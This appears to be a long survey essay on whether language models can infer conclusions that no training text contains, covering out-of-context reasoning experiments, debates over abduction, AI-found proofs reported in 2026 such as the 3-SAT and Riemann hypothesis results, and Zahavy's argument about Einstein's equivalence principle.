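Several experiments have tested whether a model can state something that follows from many training documents together but appears in none of them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training on five large cities whose names they had replaced with codes such as "City 50337". For each city they supplied 5,045 short examples, each giving its distance or compass direction from a city whose name the model knew. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example came close to identifying the coded city.

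Three exact distances are enough to fix a point on the globe. Two distances leave two possible points, and the third rules one out. The researchers had altered the distances slightly so that the model couldn't match them with figures from memory. When asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any steps. It could also use the answer. When choosing among typical foods, including dishes from neighbouring countries, it assigned 57 per cent probability to the right one.

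Other tasks gave mixed results. After seeing only inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as adding 14, models could often write down the function, but they had trouble with more complicated ones. They did badly, though better than a baseline, when two unnamed functions alternated. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks that both attempted. When the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities, so it had apparently learned the answer during training rather than working it out when asked.

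No single document gave the identity of City 50337, but the documents supported it when combined with the geography the model had already learned. The two careless diaries are a small-scale version of this. The experiment shows that a model can use support spread over thousands of documents, but not that it can go beyond that support.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3. They found that further training often amounts to adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushes it towards a concept it already has. In a related task, training a model to choose cautious options pushed it towards words such as "lowering" and "cautious". If this explanation is right, the model that identifies City 50337 attaches a new label to a place it already knows,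 and its conclusion contains no new concept. Models can also correctly describe habits they picked up in training, even though nobody trained them to describe those habits. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that one such list accounts for nearly all of this effect.

The same ability leads to mistakes. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces both good generalisations and false statements in five models to one mechanism, which links concepts that occur together whether or not one causes the other. Suppose every resident of a town in the training text speaks French and happens to own a parrot. A model that reads about a new resident may infer that this person also speaks French and owns a parrot. The text supports both inferences equally, so knowing which to trust takes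 some knowledge of why people speak French.

Mehri and Schütze studied which facts a model can build on. They made up a novel in which every place has an animal emblem, chose one animal at random for each continent, and did not tell the models that the emblem depended on the continent. They trained eleven models on the emblems of some places and tested them on others. A model that has learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab should give Munich a crab as well, because both cities are in Europe. Across 70 such made-up relations, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92 in every model) with how easily a simple classifier could read the original fact, here the continent, from the model's internal activity before the extra training. Whether a model could recall the original fact was a weaker predictor. A model may therefore state a fact correctly and still be unable to use it to learn something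 new.

These findings count against the assumption that a model should output only what its text states, paraphrases or implies. Mehri and Schütze find this assumption in much work on false statements by models. A model that followed this rule could not even guess that Mary's native language is French.

### Whether models perform abduction or only appear to

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that models produce plausible explanations but deny that they reach them by abduction. In one of their examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee, and a user asks what might have happened. The model outputs two explanations, that Bob slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and ranks slipping as more plausible. Floridi and colleagues argue that this output copies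 how people write about such cases. The training text is full of human explanations, so the most probable next words look like an explanation. They describe models as having a stochastic (probability-based) core and an abductive appearance.

They support this by pointing to differences between what models and people do. An investigator can examine Bob and discover that he has diabetes, while a model without tools can propose explanations but cannot check them. Models also tend to offer an explanation where a person would ask for more information. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes a similar point using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between lovely explanations, which are elegant and simple, and likely ones, which are probably true. Training that rewards text people find compelling favours lovely explanations.

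One reply is that Floridi and colleagues conclude too much from their description of the core. A model does produce its output by choosing the next word by its probability, but that process may still amount to an inference, just as a person's reasoning may consist of cells exchanging electrical signals. Floridi and colleagues concede a similar point, that whether a system is stochastic can depend on the level at which one describes it. Rothschild argues that a model would have to solve a hard inference problem even to pick the right passage to copy.

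Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks. They answer that the models may have been trained on many similar examples, and that a slight change of format can make them fail. This was a reasonable suspicion about the models they cite, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. It is much harder to apply to the proofs of long-standing conjectures that models found in 2026, because no worked examples existed. Floridi and colleagues also argue that giving a model a checking tool only confirms that the model lacks the ability on its own. But scientists also need instruments to check their hypotheses, and this doesn't show that they didn't form the hypotheses themselves.

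*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a task it could not pass by copying human explanations. The researchers trained it on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently been answering in German, and asked for its name. It often answered "Pangolin", which models without the training never did. It struggled to name the other two, and after seeing replies full of vowels it became less likely to say "Axolotl". This is some evidence that the model can infer a hypothesis that would explain an observation, but only in the easiest of the three cases, where it had learned the name together with the word "German" and so had only a short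 step to make.

Part of the dispute is over what "abduction" means. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, found no generally accepted definition and judged models' ability to be at an early stage. If abduction means proposing a hypothesis that would explain something surprising, models do it, often badly. If it also requires checking the hypothesis against the world, a model without tools cannot do it, and neither can a person who is only thinking. Errors alone do not distinguish models from people, since *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prior beliefs distort both abduction and deduction in models, as they do in people.

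Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, support Floridi's view with a case from physics. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in portions of size *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the light and *h* a constant. They argue that no pattern in the data suggested this and no accepted theory implied it. Planck proposed it because the older theory predicted infinite radiation, which he could not accept. On their account, a model whose numbers stay fixed faces no such consequences for being wrong, so nothing forces it to give up a rule.

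The history fits this account poorly. Planck first found a formula that matched new measurements of infrared radiation made in Berlin, and only then looked for assumptions that would yield it. The prediction of infinite energy became a famous problem some years later. His portions of energy did go beyond the measurements, as Balani and Panda say, but a large penalty for error would explain at most why he kept looking. He took the idea of counting energy in portions from a method that Ludwig Boltzmann had published in 1877.

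## Results that models have reached and that no earlier text contained

Planck could draw on methods such as Boltzmann's, but no earlier text stated his conclusion. Similarly, the AI models that solved famous open problems in 2026 were trained on text that contained definitions, techniques and partial results, but not the solutions. In at least two cases, the text also contained a widespread expert opinion that the answer was the opposite of the one the models proved.

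### The exponential time hypothesis

One such opinion concerned 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions about yes-or-no facts, each mentioning at most three of them, such as "Anna is at home, or Ben is out, or the car is in the drive". The solver has to find out whether all the conditions can hold together. People had found methods much faster than trying all 2^*n* combinations of *n* facts, but the exponent in the number of steps still grew in proportion to *n*. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, according to which there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

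Other researchers built on the hypothesis, and Lance Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The obvious way to find *k* people in a town of *n* who all know one another is to check every group of *k*, which takes about *n*^*k* steps. If the hypothesis holds, no method is fundamentally better.

The grounds for such beliefs were weak. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces two reasons, written down two years earlier, for believing a related conjecture about finding three numbers on a list that add up to zero. One was that many people had looked for a much faster method and failed, which the original text acknowledges "is not mathematical evidence". The other was personal opinion. As with Mary's native language, the documents supported a generalisation, in this case from failed attempts.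 For 3-SAT the generalisation was false, as the axioms of mathematics in the same libraries implied.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of its model Claude found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar method, and OpenAI announced its method first. Ignoring constant factors, OpenAI's method takes about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps. The exponent is *n*/2 for *n* = 2^256 and *n*/16 for *n* = 2^65,536. It keeps shrinking relative to *n*, so for any constant *c* > 0, it is below *cn* once *n* is large enough.

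The ingredients came from published work. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, including studies of octonions, a kind of eight-dimensional number, and a 2024 proof by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that two conjectures in the field cannot both be true. Like Galileo's thought experiment with the tied stones, that proof revealed a contradiction but did not establish which belief to drop.

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This check doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the intended result, so someone has to read the statement. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and a month later John D. Cook (2026) reported an even simpler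 one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Szeider also worked out how large a problem must be before OpenAI's method beats trying every combination. The better version needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So running the method on real puzzles could never have given anyone a reason to doubt the hypothesis, just as slow trains give nobody a reason to doubt that speeds simply add. Fortnow points out that the results people derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true.

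### The Riemann hypothesis

In November a model proved a statement that most mathematicians already believed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that certain zeros of his zeta function, which are connected with the prime numbers, all lie on one line. This roughly means that the primes are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and an estimate that treats each number *x* as prime with probability 1/ln *x* gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate grows not much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million.

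Earlier work had come close to proving the Riemann Hypothesis in two ways. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of it for a different kind of number system, and the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had found a comparatively simple proof of that version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that an AI had recently shown that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line.

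Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had studied the tools he thought it might need. By his own account, he saw how two ideas might combine in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding combination in the real one. Stepanov's method depends on functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to that. The new proof instead uses a long chain of theta lifts, an existing operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each link corresponds to one repetition of the zero. Claude proposed the chain's length, about √*X* links for a calculation with numbers up to *X*. Alpöge had little mastery of that branch of mathematics and says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

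The two big results of that autumn differ in how much a person guided the model. Nobody steered the model that found the 3-SAT method. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and no one can say whether Claude would have found that approach without him. Still, no earlier text contained that work's conclusion or its chain of theta lifts.

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Aaronson notes that past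 bugs in Lean have let through proofs that 0 = 1, but two of these checkers have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran all 175,187 files himself and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that passed similar checks.

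### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. The company said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A day later it withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Aaronson observed that by late November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, though several without one had failed.

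Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the model solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received. If it solved 372, it must have tried more than 3,720. It had the same training text for the problems it failed on, so having the relevant mathematics in that text is not enough to solve a problem.

One of the 372 is the speed of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two square ones with *n* rows by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowers the exponent for large matrices from 3 to about 2.81. Later work lowered it gradually, until Google DeepMind reached 2.37117 in August 2026. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25. For matrices with a thousand rows, that would mean under 6 million steps instead of a billion if one could ignore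 the constant factors, which are enormous.

Then, in late November, OpenAI's AI proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for any method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch admits that this possibility had never occurred to him. He had thought 2.25 neat enough to be the final answer, and had planned to believe it if nobody improved on it for a while, perhaps 35 days. Many specialists had expected a different number, and in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues over the decades being extremely confident that the exponent would be 2. The proof also refutes one of Björklund and Kaski's two conjectures, since that conjecture implies an exponent of 2.

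Models have also proved conjectures that most experts believed. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both are also defined for larger tables, and there are fast ways to compute the determinant. Valiant conjectured, correctly, that there is no fast way to compute the permanent with additions and multiplications. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The models' proofs agreed with what most experts had written in these cases and contradicted it for 3-SAT and matrices, which is hard to explain if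 the models were only extending the prevailing opinion.

### Physics and history

In February 2026 Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and colleagues published a formula about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the odds of a collision's outcome from a number called its amplitude. Textbooks included an argument that one family of amplitudes is zero in the simplest approximation. The physicists noticed that this argument depends on the unstated assumption that the particles' momenta are not lined up in a special way. They worked out the exceptions by hand for up to six gluons and got long, messy expressions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then found a proof in about twelve hours, and the physicists checked the formula against known equations.

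People found the false premise, and the models generalised and proved the result. No collider can test it, because the special alignment occurs only in a mathematical variant of space and time, or with momenta that are complex numbers. The result follows from an accepted theory and adds no evidence for that theory.

History differs from mathematics and theoretical physics because surviving documents usually fit more than one account of the past. The Canadian historian Mark Humphries reported in November 2026 that a model had answered an open historical question. A much smaller case, which he described in October 2025, shows how a model can infer something that nobody wrote in the document it is reading. An eighteenth-century merchant's ledger from Albany records the sale of a loaf of sugar with the figure 145, a price of 1 shilling 4 pence and a total of 19 shillings 1 penny. A Google model,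 which the company was then testing, transcribed the figure as 14 pounds 5 ounces. The total is 229 pence and the price is 16 pence, so the weight is 229/16, or 14.3125 pounds, which is exactly 14 pounds 5 ounces.

The ledger does not include the units, so the reading depends on the merchant having sold sugar by the pound and added correctly. Both are very likely, and the exact fit makes them more likely. But unlike the theorems about 3-SAT and primes, which follow from the axioms, the reading could still be false.

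### Which kinds of novelty the results have

Nobody alive had known these conclusions, so they were new to the thinker in the strongest sense. But the theorems add nothing that their premises don't imply. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on three axioms, which fit on a few lines and appear in every textbook on Lean. A sceptic can therefore say that the training text already contained the proof.

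The model's results did follow deductively from the text it was trained on, as mathematicians' results followed from the books in their libraries and Stevin's law followed from his premises. But that does not explain why the model solved 372 problems and failed on thousands of others, since the answers to most of those presumably follow from the axioms as well. The sceptic can fairly conclude that these proofs are no evidence that a model can learn contingent facts by thinking.

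The gluon formula is an in-between case. GPT-5.2 proposed it from results for up to six gluons, which implied nothing about seven, so the guess went beyond its premises. The proof then showed that the formula follows from the theory. The conclusion about Humphries's sugar loaf goes slightly beyond the ledger entry, and no proof is available that could change that.

It is harder to say whether any result introduced new concepts. The early argument that none did was based on the Erdős case. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Each point inside a square grid with unit spacing has four such neighbours. If you shrink the grid until five steps make a unit, each has twelve, because a neighbour can then also lie three steps across and four up (3² + 4² = 5²). Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than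 grids like these, so that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026.

Gasarch wrote at the time that such results might stay rare, since this one was a counterexample and "the needed math was known". By September OpenAI's models had solved ten more problems and then the Navier-Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) concedes that his view aged badly. Refuting Erdős's conjecture took infinitely many arrangements, which is close to proving a general statement, and he suspects that 99 per cent of theorems use mathematics that was already known.

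The best candidate for a new concept is a code in OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, another of the 372. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which are ways of writing data with built-in repetition so that a few spot checks expose errors. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each condition links two unknowns, and the value of either one fixes the other. You can easily tell whether every condition can hold by guessing one value and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that telling puzzles in which almost all the conditions can hold from puzzles in which almost none can is as hard as 3-SAT. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked towards a proof for years. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, her husband Aaronson quotes her first reaction to OpenAI's paper. She recognised none of the usual codes and called this one "completely new" and "bizarre".

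The code is an invention, but it fails the test that Mendel's hereditary factors pass, because the proof defines it in standard mathematical terms. In Lean, every definition in a formal proof must reduce to the language's basic terms. By that test no mathematical definition introduces a new concept, not even that of Riemann's zeta function, so the test is too strict for mathematicians and models alike. A fairer test is whether a model can define something useful that no one had thought of defining, and the code suggests that it can. None of these cases includes a new concept for something in the world, like Mendel's factors.

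### Proof without understanding

In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving a problem only stands in for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

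Moshkovitz found the unique games paper impossible to read without AI help. Rubinstein wrote the 265-page second draft of his guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of three companies' models. The main inequality in that draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) argues that mathematicians could use the ideas in all 372 solutions for many new things if they understood them, which is one reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work.

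Proofs by people have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that in his first term as a graduate student in 1985, his adviser gave him a difficult handwritten proof. He checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He properly understood the result years later, when he helped write a different proof. He also gave up on fully understanding some of the most important theorems in his field and trusted other readers. But those theorems had authors who could answer questions, whereas Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around his proof when he released it.

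The 17 million lines of Lean provide new evidence without giving readers understanding, unlike Newton's cannon, which did the opposite. The medallists' complaint about what mathematics is for is therefore serious, but it doesn't count against the claim that a model reached a conclusion no text contained, because a conclusion can be new, true and proved even if nobody can explain it.

The length of the gap varies widely. For 3-SAT, O'Donnell had a version within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and Fortnow recommends it to beginners. For the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson expects people to need years. In *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the mathematicians who advise OpenAI describe the October papers as "the beginning, not the completion".

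## The argument that Einstein's step needs more than text

None of the theorems that models proved in 2026 introduced a new idea about the physical world. Einstein introduced one when he proposed that no experiment inside a closed chest can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are structurally incapable of such a step. The International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted the paper as a position paper, and several people had replied to it by the end of the summer.

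The title refers to a diagram that Einstein drew in 1952 for his friend Maurice Solovine. Experience is at the bottom and a theory's axioms are at the top. Logic leads down from the axioms to particular statements, which people can compare with experience. Einstein thought no logical path leads up from experience to the axioms, so the scientist has to jump. Zahavy identifies this jump with abduction.

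### Zahavy's premises

Zahavy concedes a good deal. He thinks a model that started from Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. It might notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with absolute time, much as models find bugs in code. By dropping assumptions one at a time, it might even find the mistake about weak gravity that delayed Einstein and Grossmann. But he denies that it could have come up with the equivalence principle, for four reasons:

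1. There was too little data for Einstein to reach the principle by induction.
2. He could not have deduced it, because axioms are where deduction starts.
3. He reached it by abduction, using his bodily sense of weight to simulate what someone in a closed chest would feel.
4. A model trained on text has no bodily experience, so it cannot run such a simulation.

The data fit Newton's theory extremely well. Experiments had shown that a body's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which was off by 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times in a century, covering some 538 million arcseconds, so the error was about one part in 12 million. A program that changed its theory only to reduce its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy adds that it would probably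 have kept Newton's theory and added an undiscovered planet, as astronomers did.

But the agreement between the two kinds of mass is also data. In Newton's theory every body has two masses that could have differed but never do, and a theory that needs only one is simpler. A program that looked for short descriptions might therefore have found something to improve. Zahavy answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight, since Einstein spent years on complicated, wrong equations before he reached it. That is true of the finished theory, but the principle he started from in 1907 was already simple.

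Only the claim about bodily simulation is a thesis about thought experiments. Zahavy takes it from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani, who calls this way of forming hypotheses manipulative abduction. Zahavy also relies on what Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who published it in 1945. Einstein said that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking, and that its elements were visual and sometimes muscular. This is evidence for the claim, but Einstein was describing his thinking in general, decades after 1907, and his memory of chasing a light beam had become more definite with time. Even if he did find the principle by simulating a feeling, someone else might be able to find it another way.

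### A route without falling observers

Balani and Panda report a reply that Yong Zheng-Xin posted on his blog in August 2026. He pointed out that Richard Feynman had reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory, in which particles carry forces.

Feynman presented this route in lectures at Caltech in 1962 and 1963. He imagined scientists who know all the other forces, discover that large neutral masses attract each other very weakly, and ask what sort of particle could carry this force. Gravity weakens only with the square of the distance, so the particle should have no mass. It must also have a spin, a fixed property that comes in whole numbers for such particles. The spin can't be 1, because like charges would then repel each other as they do in electricity. It can't be 0, because such a force would not bend light, so they try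 2. A massless particle of spin 2 has to respond to all energy and momentum, including the energy of gravity itself, and working this out consistently leads to Einstein's equations. The equality of the two kinds of mass then follows from the theory and doesn't have to be assumed.

So an axiom in one derivation can be a theorem in another, and the equivalence principle can be deduced too. Feynman's route is also a thought experiment, though it doesn't rely on imagining what anyone feels. But Feynman already knew the theory he was trying to reach, and he started from knowledge that physicists didn't have in 1907. They built quantum field theory from the late 1920s on, after several jumps of their own, and astronomers first measured the bending of starlight in 1919. Zheng-Xin's reply shows that the equations can be derived without imagining a fall, but not how anyone could have done that with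 the physics of Einstein's day.

### What each account of thought experiments implies

If thought experiments are arguments, as Norton holds, then a model that has the premises and can draw inferences has what it needs to reach Einstein's conclusion. Going from what Newton's mechanics implies about dropped objects to a claim about every possible experiment is an ampliative step, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond the premises, but nothing in Norton's account says that taking such a step requires a body. Zahavy takes much of his history from Norton but doesn't adopt this view.

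Norton makes two claims, though, and the one about justification does not contradict Zahavy, whose claim is about how Einstein came up with the principle. Perhaps the chest supports its conclusion only as far as an argument does, and yet nobody would have thought of the conclusion without picturing the chest. To deny Zahavy's claim, Norton needs his riskier psychological claim that people who perform a thought experiment go through an argument in their heads.

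Bodily feeling also explains less of Einstein's step than Zahavy supposes. In a chest accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared, the floor presses on the man's feet as hard as it would on earth, and a ball released 1.5 metres up reaches the floor in the same 0.55 seconds. Anyone could deduce this from Newton's laws. Einstein's bold claim was that light also behaves the same way in both cases. Nobody has a feeling for that, since light crossing the chest drops by less than the width of a proton. The feeling may have drawn Einstein's attention to the likeness between gravity and acceleration, but it gave him no evidence that the likeness extends to light.

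The Platonic view leaves open whether Einstein's step needs more than text, because nobody has described the faculty by which people are supposed to perceive laws. Brown holds that the reason for believing a law does not come from the senses, so it is not obvious that a model would need a body to perceive one. But if a model did state a new law, nobody would know how to tell whether it had perceived the law or reached it in some other way.

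Nersessian's account is more favourable to Zahavy's argument. If people find consequences by running a mental model, it matters whether a language model can run one too. *Einstein World Models* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that language models acquire structured representations of space, time and colour from text alone. A model could have these representations without being able to use them to work out what happens in a scene. But a model that can run code can write a short program that simulates a ball and a floor in steps of a thousandth of a second. For the ball, this serves the same purpose as imagining the chest. For light, the programmer has to decide beforehand how light behaves in gravity, which is the thing in question, and a person who imagines the chest has the same problem.

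Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, doubts that simulation is what matters. He suggests that in Nersessian's historical cases, such as Maxwell's picture of the electromagnetic field as whirling vortices, the drawings and constructions themselves made the consequences visible. If so, a system could use them without bodily imagination. He admits that the history fits both readings.

### Giving up a default

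On Kuhn's account, a thought experiment teaches people something when it makes them revise a concept, so the question is whether a model can revise its own concepts. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested a small part of this question. They gave models incomplete structures with an obvious completion, then added conditions that ruled it out.

Here is their smallest case as a story. A parcel travels from one sender through a depot to one receiver, and someone asks how many shelves the depot has. Without more information, the simplest answer is one. Now suppose a robot rearranges the shelves every night, and two nights' work puts everything back. The robot never moves the shelf where the parcel arrives, but it does move at least one other shelf, and there are at most three shelves. Then there must be exactly three, and the robot swaps the other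 two.

Without the extra conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the obvious completion in 106 of 108 trials. With the conditions, they gave the correct one in 159 of 162. Across all fourteen models and several variants of the test, the excluded answer appeared only once in 13,300 trials. But models that gave up the obvious answer did not always find the right one. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two older models that answered without intermediate steps, broke at least one condition in 2,385 of 2,416 answers.

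This shows that a model can abandon what it would otherwise have said, at least while the reasons are in the text it is given. Its weights stay fixed, so the change does not last beyond that text unless someone trains it again. Shi and colleagues point out that they supplied the conditions, whereas a scientist has to find the anomaly and decide what it rules out. They also fixed the kind of answer. Piaget's children had similar help, since an adult chose the cars that exposed the conflict in their idea of "faster".

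A variant of the puzzle is closer to Einstein's difficulties. If the depot may have four shelves, there are two possible answers, because a fourth shelf could also stay where it is. Someone who chooses four may later learn that the robot leaves only one shelf in place, and then has to change the earlier answer. Einstein was in a similar position when he assumed that space around the sun is flat. Shi and colleagues prove that such dead ends exist, but have not yet tested whether models recover from them.

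### Whether text passes on experience

Mach gives the best support for Zahavy's claim that text is not enough. He thought that people put only a small part of their experience into words, so everything ever written would leave most of it out. The experiments with tilted glasses show how this could matter. Many people who tilt the glasses correctly give the wrong answer when asked, so what they write about the problem will be wrong too. Mill's dyer could not have written down his recipe.

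Yet people record a great deal of experience without meaning to. Hardly anyone writes that a dropped cup did not stay in the air, but many stories make sense only if cups fall. Learning how cups behave would therefore help a model predict those stories. Text also states some things that people otherwise know by feel. Textbooks contain the geometry needed to calculate which glass spills first, without any feel for pouring. Stevin's readers had only a feeling that a heavy loop will not start turning by itself, but modern books state that perpetual motion is impossible.

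Balani and Panda report an argument by Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé that models work with symbols people have already connected to the world, so the models do not have to make that connection themselves. Farmer makes a similar point about scientific diagrams and notation. People with bodies developed them, but he thinks using them does not require a body.

So text passes on some of the experience that Mach had in mind, though nobody has measured how much. It is hard to name an experience that Einstein needed for his step and could not have found in print. The facts about falling bodies were in physics textbooks. Even the idea that a falling man does not feel his weight follows from Newton's mechanics, so Einstein did not need to experience a fall to arrive at it.

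### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Zahavy divides the thought experiment about the chest into two stages. Einstein first imagined an observation and then looked for its best explanation. Zahavy says that existing tests, such as François Chollet's ARC puzzles, cover the second stage. In each puzzle, the solver usually sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has too few examples to rely on statistics and no instructions to deduce the rule from, so Zahavy counts finding it as an abductive leap.

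In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version of the test, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The third version puts the player in small game-like worlds and gives no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported in March 2026 that people could solve all of these worlds and that the best models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

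By Zahavy's own description, models can now infer a hidden rule from a handful of cases, including by intervening and watching the result. He can still say, as he did in January, that ARC leaves out the imagined physical sensation. A better reason for caution is that ARC's designers put a rule in every puzzle and tell the solver when the answer is right. Before Einstein, physicists had known for two centuries that bodies fall at the same rate, and nobody had told them there was anything to solve.

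### Recognising two things as one

Farmer's main reply concerns what he calls identity abduction, the hypothesis that two things people have studied separately are really the same. He counts a case only if it meets four conditions:

- The prompt did not supply the match.
- The hypothesis says exactly what corresponds to what.
- It has a consequence that someone can check independently.
- The check comes after the hypothesis.

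His example is from 10 July 2026. Passing gravitational waves can leave a small permanent displacement, which physicists call memory. Claude Fable 5 was given a diagram of a mathematical model of this effect and asked to search the web for similar-looking images and check whether their sources suggested improvements. The diagram showed a pattern of short lines on a sphere. Claude noted that astronomers draw such lines when they use slight distortions in images of distant galaxies to map matter, and proposed that the two fields use the same underlying calculation.

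One can check this by splitting the pattern on the sphere into components numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, from coarse to fine. Apart from a constant factor, both calculations multiply component ℓ by (ℓ − 1) × ℓ × (ℓ + 1) × (ℓ + 2), which is 0 only for components 0 and 1. So both calculations lose only those two components, and the astronomers' method for working backwards from the distortions also works for memory.

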